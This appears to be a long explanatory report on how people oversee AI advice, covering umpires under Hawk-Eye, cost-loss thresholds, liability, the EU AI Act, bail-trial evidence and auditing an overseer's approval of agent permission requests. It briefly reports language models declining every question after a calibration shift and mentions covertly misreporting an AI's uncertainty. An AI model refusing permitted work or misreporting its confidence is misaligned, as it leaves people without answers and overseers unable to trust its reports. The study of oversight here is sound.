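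Umpires in professional tennis make line calls without advice from an AI, but they know that one may publicly overturn them. In 2006, players gained the right to challenge a call and have the Hawk-Eye camera system review it. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares umpires' mistakes in 109 matches without review and 589 with it. This comparison was possible because Hawk-Eye had recorded where balls landed at some tournaments before players could challenge calls.

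A wrong "out" call is harder for an umpire to put right than a wrong "in" call. If Hawk-Eye overturns an "in" call during a rally, the point is settled. A wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too. Under Hawk-Eye review, umpires made more wrong "in" calls and fewer wrong "out" calls. For balls that landed up to 20 mm out, the rate of wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points from about 25%. For balls that landed up to 20 mm in, the rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points.

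This shift was towards the mistake that review was more likely to expose. For balls within 100 mm of the line, review corrected 33.8% of wrong "in" calls but only 21.6% of wrong "out" calls, so the risk of exposure alone would not explain the shift. Umpires seem to have cared more about how awkward a mistake was to correct. Knowing that Hawk-Eye would correct them didn't make them careless, since their overall error rate within 100 mm fell by 1.1 percentage points, though that change could be due to chance.

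The tournaments did not adopt review at random, which weakens the conclusion. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments observed both with and without review, the shift was about 30% smaller and no longer statistically significant. But umpires also adjusted within matches. After Hawk-Eye overturned a call, they became less likely to make the same kind of mistake on later close balls, especially if the mistake had been a wrong "out" call.

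If both kinds of remaining mistake are equally bad and corrections cost nothing, accounting for how umpires respond to review justifies spending about 32% more on it than assuming they behave as before. If a wrong "in" call is more than about four times as bad as a wrong "out" call, accounting for their response lowers the estimated value of review. An organisation that adds an automated check to its overseers' work should therefore measure each type of error separately, before and after the change.

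### Who should set the threshold

The overseer knows the case best but may set the threshold to avoid blame. An employer sees many cases and can compare the total costs, but it may not bear all of them. Suppose the hospital pays only 4 of the 20 units of damage from a harmful change, and patients suffer the other 16. The hospital's own threshold would then be 1/4, and it would hold only the 50 changes at 0.60:

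| Threshold | Cost to hospital | Cost to patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, counting all the harm | 540 | 160 | 700 |
| 0.25, counting only the hospital's share | 330 | 1,120 | 1,450 |

By ignoring the harm to patients, the hospital would save 210 units and cost its patients 960.

Patients who set the threshold themselves might make the reverse mistake. If delays did them no harm, they would want the hospital to hold every change that carried any risk. In practice delays would do them some harm, for instance if a hold postponed an improvement to their care, and they would probably disagree about how much that mattered.

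A regulator can take both sides into account, but it knows less about each workplace and is likely to set one cutoff for many of them, with the losses described above. It could instead make the hospital compensate patients in full for harm. The hospital would then have a reason to choose 0.05, and the regulator would not need to calculate that number. This works only if patients can discover and prove the harm, which is difficult with a software fault.

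Dividing the job is probably the best arrangement. Patients and staff should help estimate the harms, for example with the point-weighing method that Jacobs and colleagues tested on health students. The employer can publish the resulting threshold, and the regulator can require the threshold to account for harm to outsiders. The overseer then applies the threshold to each case and adds evidence the AI lacks.

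### Sharing liability and protecting overrides

According to *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, the law has traditionally placed liability on clinicians, but legal frameworks must now address how to divide it among clinicians, developers, manufacturers and healthcare organisations. Radiologists were divided in a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, with 41% of respondents expecting the radiologist to take legal responsibility for an AI's bad outcome and another 41% favouring sharing it with the manufacturer.

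However, sharing liability can distort the threshold. If the AI's manufacturer paid half of every loss from a harmful change, the hospital's share would fall from 20 units to 10 and its threshold would rise to 0.10. The hospital would then have no financial reason to hold the 300 changes at 0.10. The manufacturer would have a reason to exaggerate risks, because it would pay for harmful releases but not for needless holds.

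A better rule might make the manufacturer liable when the AI's probabilities are miscalibrated, and the hospital liable for risks that the AI estimated correctly. If the AI gives 300 changes a 0.10 probability of harm and 30 of them are harmful, its probabilities were calibrated, so the hospital would be liable for releasing those changes. A court would need the AI's whole record to decide who was at fault, because a single accident cannot show whether the probabilities were calibrated.

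An employer can also protect overseers who override the AI for good reasons by promising not to penalise an override if the overseer recorded the reason before anyone knew the outcome. The double-reading experiment suggests that jurors, too, give credit for an independent judgment made in advance. Telling jurors the AI's error rates is another inexpensive remedy.

The findings of Angelova and colleagues are a reason not to protect every override. Some reasons for overriding are easier to check than others. If the hospital's overseer holds a change with a 0.10 risk because the hospital's threshold is 0.05, an auditor can confirm the reason with simple arithmetic. If the overseer releases it because an engineer saw no problem, the auditor needs to know how often such changes have proved harmful. An employer could protect this kind of override while it collects the data, then withdraw the protection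 if the engineer's opinion adds nothing. The auditor should sample decisions that ended well as well as ones that ended badly, since a good decision at a 0.02 risk will still go wrong one time in fifty.

### Who has the final say

An organisation could avoid disputes about overrides by giving the AI the final decision, but the human might then make less effort. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organisation that must give authority to either the human or the AI. The AI finds the organisation's best option with probability E. The human prefers a different option, and finds the available options with a probability that depends on their effort. The human's favourite option is worth a share α of the best option's value to the organisation, and the organisation's best option is worth a share β of the favourite's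 value to the human. Whoever has authority chooses their preferred option if they find it, and otherwise accepts what the other has found.

In the simplest version of the model, the human's chance of finding the options is 1 − βE with authority and 1 − E without it. The human therefore works harder with authority, but in both cases makes less effort as the AI improves. Suppose E is 0.4 and β is 0.5. The human's chance of success is then 0.8 with authority and 0.6 without. The organisation's average result, as a share of the best possible, depends on how closely the human's aims match its own:

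| Value of the human's favourite to the organisation (α) | Human has authority | AI has authority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.58 |

The human should have the final say when their aims are close to the organisation's, and the AI should have it when they are far apart. Heavy private blame moves an overseer's aims away from the organisation's. Removing the blame may be better than removing the overseer, because it keeps the overseer's extra effort.

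A better AI can also make the result worse. In the version of the model where the human and the organisation want the same thing, a human without an AI always finds the best option. With an AI that succeeds half the time, the human makes less effort and also succeeds only half the time, so together they find the best option 75% of the time. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may sometimes prefer a less reliable AI than it could have, or even one whose choices the human dislikes, to keep the human working. This theoretical result depends on how strongly people's effort responds to the AI.

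### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives human overseers of high-risk AI systems a formal role. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out what these systems must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, known as automation bias
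- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it

Legislators postponed these rules partly because the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery or medical devices. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

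Article 14 sets no threshold and no rule for weighing one kind of error against another. An overseer who held changes at 0.05 and one who held them at 0.5 could both meet its requirements. This flexibility is sensible for a law that covers so many uses, but it leaves the choice of threshold to developers, employers and overseers, whose costs of error may differ from those of the people affected.

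The article also treats over-reliance mainly as something overseers need to be aware of. The hospital's overseer with b = 3 knows the AI's limits fully and is free to override it, but still releases the changes at 0.10 because they have a lot to lose personally by overriding. *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes the related criticism that the Act, by focusing on the companies that provide AI systems, does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. The employer controls much of that context, including what happens to an overseer who disagrees with the AI and is wrong.

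## How people respond to the advice

The AI saves the hospital 300 units on every 1,000 changes only if the overseer holds the 500 changes above the hospital's threshold. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith describe the cost-loss model as prescriptive because it specifies how a user should act. They argue that working out what a forecast is worth in practice also requires a descriptive model of how users do act.

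### The cry-wolf model

In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy raises false alarms about a wolf, and the villagers then ignore a real one. Roulston and Smith assign costs to the story. If six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10 and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, the cost-loss ratio is 0.1. By the cost-loss rule, the boy should call whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Up to nine in ten of his calls could then be false, but the villagers in the fable stop responding after two or three false alarms.

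Let q be the compliance rate, the probability that the user acts on a warning. When the probability of the event is p, the average cost is pL without a warning and qC + (1 − q)pL with one. Write c for C/L and w for the probability above which the forecaster warns. If the forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average cost in units of L is

J = 1/2 + q[c(1 − w) − (1 − w²)/2].

The 1/2 is the cost with no warnings. The bracket is the cost of taking every precaution the forecaster advises, minus the losses those precautions prevent. If q is fixed, J is lowest at w = c, the usual threshold. People who ignore a constant share of warnings make the forecasts less valuable but give the forecaster no reason to change the threshold.

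Now suppose that compliance rises with the threshold, because a higher threshold produces fewer false alarms. Roulston and Smith start with the simplest version, q = w. The slope of J is then

c(1 − 2w) − 1/2 + 3w²/2,

which is zero when

w = [2c + √(4c² − 6c + 3)]/3.

When c is close to 0, meaning that the user would lose far more from the event than from a precaution, the best threshold is 1/√3, or about 58%, rather than the near-0 threshold of the ordinary rule. Roulston and Smith point out that the UK's severe weather service used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings, which would be much too high under the ordinary rule.

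They then let tolerance of false alarms vary by setting q = w^m, where a larger m means less tolerance. For a cost-loss ratio of 0.01, adjusting the threshold saves the most when m is about 0.2. The best threshold is then about 0.30, and using it instead of 0.01 cuts the average cost by more than half. The table gives the costs from their formula for evenly spread forecasts.

| Compliance | Warning threshold | Share of warnings followed | Average cost (units of L) |
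|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.01 | 100% | 0.010 |
| m = 0.2 | 0.01 | 40% | 0.305 |
| m = 0.2 | 0.30 | 79% | 0.148 |
| m = 1 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.495 |
| m = 1 | 0.58 | 58% | 0.310 |

Even the best threshold recovers only part of the loss. With m = 0.2, the cost is still about 15 times what it would be if everyone complied.

The savings are smaller in other conditions. The largest saving is about 30% at a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 and almost zero at 0.5. Adjusting the threshold saves less than 5% when events are rare and users are intolerant of false alarms, which is probably the case for severe weather. These users respond only to near-certain warnings, which are very rare.

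### Limits of the model

The assumption that q = w is severe. With evenly spread forecasts and a threshold of 0.01, about half of all warnings would be correct, but 99% of people would ignore them. Roulston and Smith chose the formula because it is easy to solve, and they say the real relationship between false alarms and compliance is poorly understood. They add that people may copy their neighbours, and that compliance may depend on recent false alarms, in which case the best threshold would change over time.

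The model also assumes that users are equally likely to follow every warning, whatever its probability. Suppose the AI gives the hospital only "hold" or "release" recommendations, and its cutoff of 0.10 marks 500 changes as "hold". Of these "hold" recommendations, 82% are false alarms. If the overseer follows half of them at random and releases everything else, the hospital's cost is 1,350 units instead of 700. Raising the cutoff to 0.20 would reduce false alarms to 70% of "hold" recommendations, but it would lower the cost only if compliance rose above 65%.

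Now suppose the overseer can see the probabilities and still ignores 250 of the 500 recommendations, but only ones for changes at 0.10. The cost is 950 units. The compliance rate is the same as before, and the overseer has avoided 400 units by ignoring the weakest warnings. Showing the probability may therefore help more than raising the cutoff, if people use it this way.

False alarms also take up time. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, point out that advice can improve an expert's decision only by contradicting it, and that experts spend considerable time resolving contradictions. They propose an AI that stays silent when its advice is unlikely to be worth this time. Suppose an engineer plans to release a change, considering an objection costs k units, and the engineer accepts objections with probability a. An objection is worthwhile on average when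 a(pL − C) is greater than k, or

p > (C + k/a)/L.

If k is 0.8 and a is 0.5, the hospital's AI should object only above 0.13, although the threshold for holding is still 0.05. Wolczynski and colleagues tested their own more elaborate method on real data but with simulated experts, so its benefit to real experts is uncertain.

### Telling good advice from bad

Researchers often define appropriate reliance as following the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this definition mixes up two problems. A person may follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, or may follow it about the right number of times but in the wrong cases.

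Suppose an engineer's first judgment differs from the AI's recommendation on 100 changes, and all mistakes are equally harmful. The AI is right on 90% of the 50 routine changes and 30% of the 50 unusual ones. The engineer is right whenever the AI is wrong.

| Policy | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Always follow the engineer | 40 |
| Always follow the AI | 60 |
| Follow the AI on routine changes only | 80 |

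The baseline, R₀, is the 60 correct decisions made by the better of the two fixed policies. The benchmark, R, is the best achievable result, 80 correct decisions. Even an overseer who reaches the benchmark follows 5 wrong recommendations and rejects 15 right ones. Under the usual definition, these would count as over-reliance and under-reliance, although nobody with the same information could have avoided them.

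Suppose the real overseer follows the AI on 40 of the routine changes and 20 of the unusual ones, with no further skill in choosing between them. This produces 64 correct decisions, which Guo and colleagues call B. The overseer has followed the AI 60 times, compared with the ideal of 50. Someone who also had to follow it 60 times, but chose the best cases, would get 76 right. Call this Rᵐ. The two losses are then

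reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ)/(R − R₀) = 4/20 = 20%

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B)/(R − R₀) = 12/20 = 60%.

The overseer achieved the remaining 20% of the possible gain. Telling this overseer to trust the AI less would address only the smaller loss.

Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalyzed *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, an online experiment by Bansal and others. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from an American law school entrance test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Some saw no explanation of the AI's answer, and the rest saw one of three kinds. In every group, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly improve their results. Bansal and others suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more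 often than was ideal, but that this accounted for very little of the loss. Most of the loss came from people misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept.

The main benchmark in this reanalysis assumes an ideal participant who picks the right answer whenever either the person or the AI had it, so it probably overstates the avoidable loss. But Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more cautious benchmark.

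They also reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, in which the AI was better than the participants. Even an ideal combination of the two would have been only slightly better than the AI alone. Participants who knew the AI's accuracy had lower discrimination loss than those who saw a heatmap of the words behind its prediction.

In a third experiment, by Fogliato and others, participants saw a defendant's profile and an AI's assessment, then gave both a probability of re-arrest and a yes-or-no prediction. Guo and colleagues found that participants did better with probabilities than with yes-or-no answers, and that no fixed cutoff explained how they turned one into the other. An organisation could therefore ask its overseers for a probability and apply the cutoff itself.

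### Evidence from many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

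| Comparison | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the stronger of the two did better alone than they did together. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the last two rows with experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the figures were 73%, 81% and 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Guo and colleagues would call this low discrimination loss.

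Human-AI combinations did worse on tasks with a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), such as an overseer's choice between holding and releasing, than on creative tasks (+0.19), though the gain on creative tasks could be due to chance. On average, neither showing the AI's confidence nor providing explanations made a significant difference, so displaying a probability may not be enough to improve decisions. However, the studies varied widely, and the average can't show whether confidence helps users who know their own threshold.

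More recent evidence is mixed. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that adds new studies automatically, covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. It finds an average gain of 0.53 over people alone and an average shortfall of 0.35 against the better of the person or the AI alone. These averages are slightly worse than those from the earlier, much smaller body of evidence. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that the pessimistic average comes from paying too little attention to whether people could learn.

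In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people did better with GPT-4o than the model did alone. GPT-4o raised their performance by 24 percentage points, and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 16. People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone. Both models date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger. If the pattern found by Vaccaro and colleagues still holds, people who work with stronger models will more often add mistakes and do worse than the AI alone, as the hotel-review participants did.

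These studies measure accuracy, error or quality, but few overseers care only about those. Judged on accuracy alone, the hospital's overseer would be rated poorly for overriding an AI with a cutoff of one half, because the overrides make the hospital's decisions less accurate even though they halve its costs. An organisation that wants to know whether its overseers improve on the AI therefore has to weight errors by their costs.

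### A trial with judges

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this with real decisions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether an arrested person must pay cash bail or can go free on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. In a randomised trial of 1,891 cases, the judge received an algorithm's recommendation in about half of them, along with its scores for the risks that the person would fail to appear in court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one.

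The researchers could not observe whether people who had to pay bail would have offended on a signature bond, so they compared cases with and without advice. Chance decided which cases came with advice, so both groups should include about the same share of people who would not have offended. If the judge gives signature bonds to fewer of these people in one group, needless bail must be more common in that group by the same amount. The researchers could therefore measure the change in each kind of error without knowing the total number of errors.

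The advice changed some decisions but did not make them detectably better. The judge agreed with the algorithm in 69.9% of cases without seeing its recommendation and 75.5% after seeing it. Where the algorithm recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it 43% of the time without the recommendation and 52% with it. The overall share of people required to pay bail stayed at about 25%. Neither needless bail nor wrongful release changed significantly, and there was no clear evidence that the judge was overriding the right recommendations.

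The algorithm recommended bail more often than the judge imposed it, and following its advice alone would have led to more needless bail. The judge's reluctance to follow it resembles the villagers' response to the boy who cried wolf, but the trial did not vary the number of false alarms, so we can't tell whether they caused the reluctance.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also ask which costs of error would justify giving the judge the advice. Let r be the harm of needless bail divided by the harm of a wrongful release. The advice is worth giving if

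(fall in wrongful releases) > r × (rise in needless bail).

Testing this for many values of r shows at which values the data favour the advice, count against it or are inconclusive. Neither kind of error changed significantly, so the trial provides little support for either choice.

The ratios the researchers report come from a different comparison, between the judge alone and the algorithm alone. For new crimes, the data favour the judge when r is at least 1.78. In a longer preprint with the same title, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crimes. If correct decisions have no cost, a ratio of r means requiring bail when the probability of the outcome is above r/(1 + r). The thresholds are then 0.64 for new crimes, 0.62 for missed court dates and 0.26 for violent crimes.

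The result is unclear below those ratios, and the data do not favour the algorithm at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. Someone who considers a violent crime ten times as bad as needless bail has a ratio of 0.1, which is in the unclear range, so the trial doesn't show whether the judge or the algorithm is better by that person's standard. The results are also interim and cover about 40% of the cases in the full trial.

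The researchers then looked for cases when the judge should see the advice. The best rule they found for new crimes provides it only when the two main risk scores are fairly high and the algorithm also warns of violence. This would lower the error rate by only about one percentage point compared with never giving advice.

### What to show an overseer

If people take in an AI's probabilities imperfectly, a designer might want to adjust the probabilities they are shown. The experiment with 300 novices in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* shows both the appeal and the danger of doing so. The participants first judged the probability that each of 100 white blood cells was cancerous, and learned the correct answer after each judgment. They then judged another 100 cells and saw the AI's prediction after each judgment. Finally, they judged cells without seeing the AI's predictions or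 the correct answers.

Each participant saw one of three versions of the same AI. One showed its original probabilities, which were too cautious for an AI that was right 94% of the time. Another showed recalibrated probabilities, much closer to 0 and 1, and the third showed only a category. The reliability term, where lower is better, was 0.036 for the original probabilities and 0.005 for the recalibrated ones.

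Only the original version improved people's own calibration. That group's reliability term fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while those of the other two groups hardly changed. The novices were far too confident at first. Almost half of their answers were either 10% or lower or 90% or higher, though they classified only about 70% of cells correctly. The cautious AI, unlike the well-calibrated one, showed them a level of doubt that suited their own ability.

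Participants who saw probabilities learned to be cautious in general, but showed no sign of having learned which cells were difficult. All three groups improved about equally at telling the cells apart. The participants were online volunteers doing one task in one session, so the effect may not last or extend to experts.

An overseer who decides with the AI present has different needs. Suppose a designer made the AI in the running example look more cautious by halving the log-odds of every forecast. The AI would then give the 500 safest changes a forecast of 0.125 instead of 0.02. A hospital overseer who took these forecasts at face value would hold every change, at a cost of 1,000 units instead of 700.

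Exaggerating the AI's confidence would do as much damage. The study cites earlier work in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI overstated its confidence, because they trusted it more. But doubling the log-odds would turn a forecast of 0.10 into 0.012, which is below the hospital's threshold, and the hospital's cost would again be 1,000 units.

A single display can't serve both real decisions and teaching. The overseer should see calibrated probabilities when making real decisions, and any version designed for teaching should be labelled as such and kept to separate training. The study warns against covertly misreporting an AI's uncertainty and recommends keeping the calibrated probability available.

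### What an approval rate shows

AI agents that can run commands or change files often ask a person for permission first. The share of requests that people approve is easy to record, but a very high share proves neither that the agent is trustworthy nor that people are approving requests without reading them.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. It leaves out studies that recorded only how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer. A person may agree because they had already reached the same conclusion, or may be complying with a system that happens to be accurate. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know whether the advice was right and, ideally, what the person thought before seeing it.

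Suppose an agent asks permission to release each of the 1,000 software changes, and the overseer approves 95% of the requests.

| Requests refused | Cost to hospital | Cost to test site |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 changes at 0.60 | 1,450 | 190 |
| 50 changes at random | 1,950 | 240 |

At the test site, 95% is the correct approval rate if the overseer refuses the right requests. If the overseer refuses at random, approving everything would be better, at a cost of 200 units. At the hospital, 95% is far too high in either case, because the hospital should refuse half of the requests given its costs of error.

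An organisation can therefore use the approval rate to detect a wrong threshold if it knows how many requests it should refuse, given the consequences of error, but it can't use the rate to confirm that the overseer is refusing the right ones. Changes in the rate are also hard to interpret. If the agent stopped asking about its 500 safest changes, the hospital's ideal approval rate would fall from 50% to zero without the overseer becoming any stricter.

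A more direct test is to plant requests that the overseer should refuse, with safeguards so that approving them does no harm. If an overseer approved all of 20 such requests, their true rate of catching them would probably be below 14%. The planted requests need to resemble real ones, or the test will measure only whether the overseer notices something odd.

### Auditing an overseer's threshold

Past decisions can show what threshold an overseer has really been using. An auditor groups the cases by the AI's forecast and works out what share the overseer held in each group. The implied threshold is the forecast at which the overseer is equally likely to hold or release. Suppose the hospital's record is:

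| AI's forecast | Changes | Held | Share held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| 0.10 | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| 0.20 | 150 | 120 | 80% |
| 0.60 | 50 | 50 | 100% |

The share passes one half between 0.10 and 0.20. Interpolating on the log-odds scale gives an implied threshold of about 0.13, whereas the correct threshold for the hospital's costs is 0.05. This overseer has acted as if a wrongful release were about 7 times as bad as a needless hold, when it is 19 times as bad.

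If the overseer's choices within each group were no better than random, these decisions cost the hospital about 1,015 units. Consistently applying a threshold of 0.13 would have cost 1,000, and consistently applying the right threshold would have cost 700. The wrong threshold therefore accounts for 300 of the roughly 315 avoidable units, so correcting it should be the priority. For another overseer, inconsistency might account for most of the avoidable cost.

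Before correcting anyone, the auditor should check whether the overseer knew something that the AI did not. The overseer released 210 of the changes with a forecast harm probability of 0.10. If the overseer chose them at random, about 21 should have been harmful. If only 8 were, the overseer was probably spotting the safer ones, because chance alone would produce 8 or fewer less than 1% of the time. The cost for all the changes at 0.10 would then be 250 units, compared with 300 for holding them all, so applying the threshold strictly would have made the hospital worse off.

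The average risk can be low even when some of the decisions were bad. Those 210 changes might consist of 150 with a 1% risk and 60 with an 11% risk, in which case the hospital should have held the 60. The auditor can look for such decisions by examining the releases the overseer was least sure about. The auditor also needs to check a sample of the changes the overseer held, because their outcomes are otherwise unknown.

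An overseer who fears blame for delays could produce the same implied threshold as one who doesn't know how serious a failure would be, or one who thinks the AI exaggerates risk. To tell these causes apart, the hospital can ask overseers to write down their own probability before they see the AI's forecast and again before they decide. If the final probabilities are accurate but the decisions don't follow from them, the hospital can correct the threshold or apply it automatically. If the probabilities are wrong, a new threshold would not help, and the overseer needs better evidence about when the AI is right.

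## When the AI's record does not vouch for its next answer

Every calculation so far has used past cases to judge the next one, which assumes that forecasts will relate to outcomes as they did before. If 2% of the changes the AI marked 0.02 last year were harmful, about 2% of the changes it marks 0.02 this year should be harmful. The assumption can fail because conditions change, the worst losses are too rare to appear in any record, the AI gains from a favourable decision, or nobody learns the outcome.

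### When conditions change

Some shifts are easy to correct. Suppose the share of harmful changes at the hospital rises from 10% to 25%, perhaps because of a careless new supplier, but harmful and harmless changes each look the same to the AI as before. Statisticians call this label shift. The odds of harm then rise by the same factor for every forecast:

new odds = forecast odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds).

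The base-rate odds have gone from 1/9 to 1/3, so the factor is 3. A forecast of 0.02 now means a risk of 0.058, which is above the hospital's threshold of 0.05, so the hospital should hold every change. If an overseer kept releasing the changes marked 0.02, the cost would be about 1,067 units per 1,000 changes, compared with 1,000 for holding them all.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the same correction in log-odds and says it needs 50 to 200 new outcomes. That is enough to correct the probabilities roughly, but it may not settle a decision near a threshold. The hospital should hold the changes marked 0.02 only if the new base rate is above about 22%. After 100 new cases, an estimate of 25% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the overseer could not be sure that the rate is above the threshold, though a mistake this close to it would do little harm.

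The mix of cases can change too. In the earlier login example, a fifth of the changes marked 0.02 were login changes with an 8% risk, and the rest had a 0.5% risk. If login changes came to make up two thirds of the group, its risk would rise from 2% to 5.5%. The overseer could work this out from the old record by giving the login changes more weight. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) states that such reweighting requires each kind of case to carry the same risk as before and the old record to cover every kind the AI now encounters. Reweighting could not give the risk of the first change written for a new surgical robot, because the old record would contain no cases of that kind.

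Language models often need to be recalibrated with data from the new setting. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) used one collection of multiple-choice questions to set a confidence cutoff, below which a model declines to answer, and then applied it to another collection. With this cutoff, one model answered 28.8% of the new questions, compared with 69.5% when the cutoff was set using questions of the new kind. Two other models answered none. The models failed by being too cautious, but a model that never answers is no use to an overseer. *CALIBER* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for a method that trains models to state their confidence before and after reasoning. Training on maths problems also improved calibration on science and trivia questions, though sizeable errors remained.

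### Spotting unfamiliar cases

An overseer can look for unfamiliar cases without waiting for outcomes. Yu and colleagues measured how far each day's weather and river flow were from their training data, allowing for how much each measurement usually varies and how the measurements move together. They flagged any day that was farther away than 95% of the training days. For software, the measurements might be the size of a change, the number of files it touches and the age of the code. A more sensitive detector also flags a larger number of familiar cases. When Yu and colleagues lowered the cutoff from 99% to 80%, the share of flagged days on the original river rose from 1.2% to 16.6%.

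The overseer should choose a default for flagged cases in advance. At the hospital, if fewer than half of the flagged changes are harmful, a perfect check at 0.5 units is a better default than holding. The check also starts a new record of outcomes. At the test site, releasing remains the better default unless more than half of the flagged changes are harmful.

Sending every flagged case to a reviewer caps the expected cost, however bad the AI's forecasts have become. With the costs in the Columbia River study, the cap is 1 unit per case if the reviewer is always right and 6 units if the reviewer is right 95% of the time.

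A flag marks a forecast as unreliable but does not provide a better one. When a forecast of 0.02 is flagged, the true probability might be 0.01 or 0.30. If the overseer applies the default to every flagged case, the AI contributes nothing to those decisions. This happened when Yu and colleagues moved their classifier to new rivers and the safeguard flagged every day's forecast. To make the forecasts useful again, the overseer needs outcomes from the new conditions.

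Measuring distance also misses shifts in risk that don't affect the measurements. Suppose the hospital connects new infusion pumps that crash on commands the old pumps ignored. The code looks the same as before, but the risk of changes marked 0.02 rises to 0.08. The overseer can detect this only from outcomes, and could stop deferring whenever 6 or more of the last 100 released changes in this group turn out to be harmful. A set of 100 would trigger this rule 1.5% of the time if the risk were still 0.02, and 82% of the time if it were 0.08. By the time 100 changes had been released at the higher risk, the hospital would have lost about 60 units more than if it had held them.

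### Losses too rare for the record

Suppose a loss is 1,000 times as large as the cost of preventing it, so the threshold is 0.001. An overseer wants to be 95% confident that the changes an AI marks as safe have a risk below that. If the risk were exactly 0.001, the chance of seeing n harmless cases in a row would be 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 0.05 when

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999,

which is about 3,000. A single harmful case would raise the number to about 4,700.

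Even an AI with a true risk of 0.0005, half the threshold, would have only a 22% chance of passing this test by completing 3,000 cases without harm. The cases must also be independent. If 3,000 changes share a hidden fault that will cause harm on the same day next year, they are closer to one observation than to 3,000.

The usual scores cannot replace a long record. Suppose the true risk is 0.01 and the AI states 0.0001. The error adds about 0.0001 to the Brier score, too little to notice. But each release leads to an average loss of 10 units, when holding would lose 1.

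Engineers often try to reach a very low risk by combining safeguards. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, all three fail together one time in 1,000. But if there is also a 1% chance of a fault that disables all three, that risk rises to about 11 in 1,000. About 29 trials without a failure are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that one safeguard fails no more than one time in ten, but testing each safeguard separately could easily miss the shared fault.

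Making the loss smaller is often easier. Suppose the hospital first releases each change to 1% of its machines, and any fault shows up there before it can spread. The loss falls from 1,000 units to 10 and the threshold rises to 0.1, so 29 harmless cases give the same assurance that previously required 3,000. A staged release does not work for faults that appear only after a long delay or at full scale.

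### Losses that cannot be undone

The cost-loss rule minimises average expense over a long run of decisions, but an irreversible loss can end the run. Suppose releasing a change saves 1 unit but carries a 0.0005 risk of a failure that costs 1,000 units and closes the hospital for good. The average loss is 0.5 units, which is less than the 1 unit saved, so under the rule, the change should be released. After 1,000 such releases, the chance that the hospital is still open is 61%.

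The figure for L is too low here because it omits the value of everything the hospital would have done had it stayed open. If that is worth 10,000 units, L is 11,000, the threshold falls to about 0.00009, and the overseer should hold the change. People may refuse to put a finite figure on some losses, such as a great many deaths. The threshold is then zero, and the rule forbids any release that carries a risk of such a loss.

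However, refusing can carry the same risk. Suppose the change is a security fix, and holding it leaves a 0.002 chance of an attack that would do the same damage. Holding costs 1 + 0.002L on average and releasing costs pL, so releasing is cheaper when

p < 1/L + 0.002.

This threshold never falls below 0.002, however large L is. The overseer has to compare two small probabilities and may not have a long record for either.

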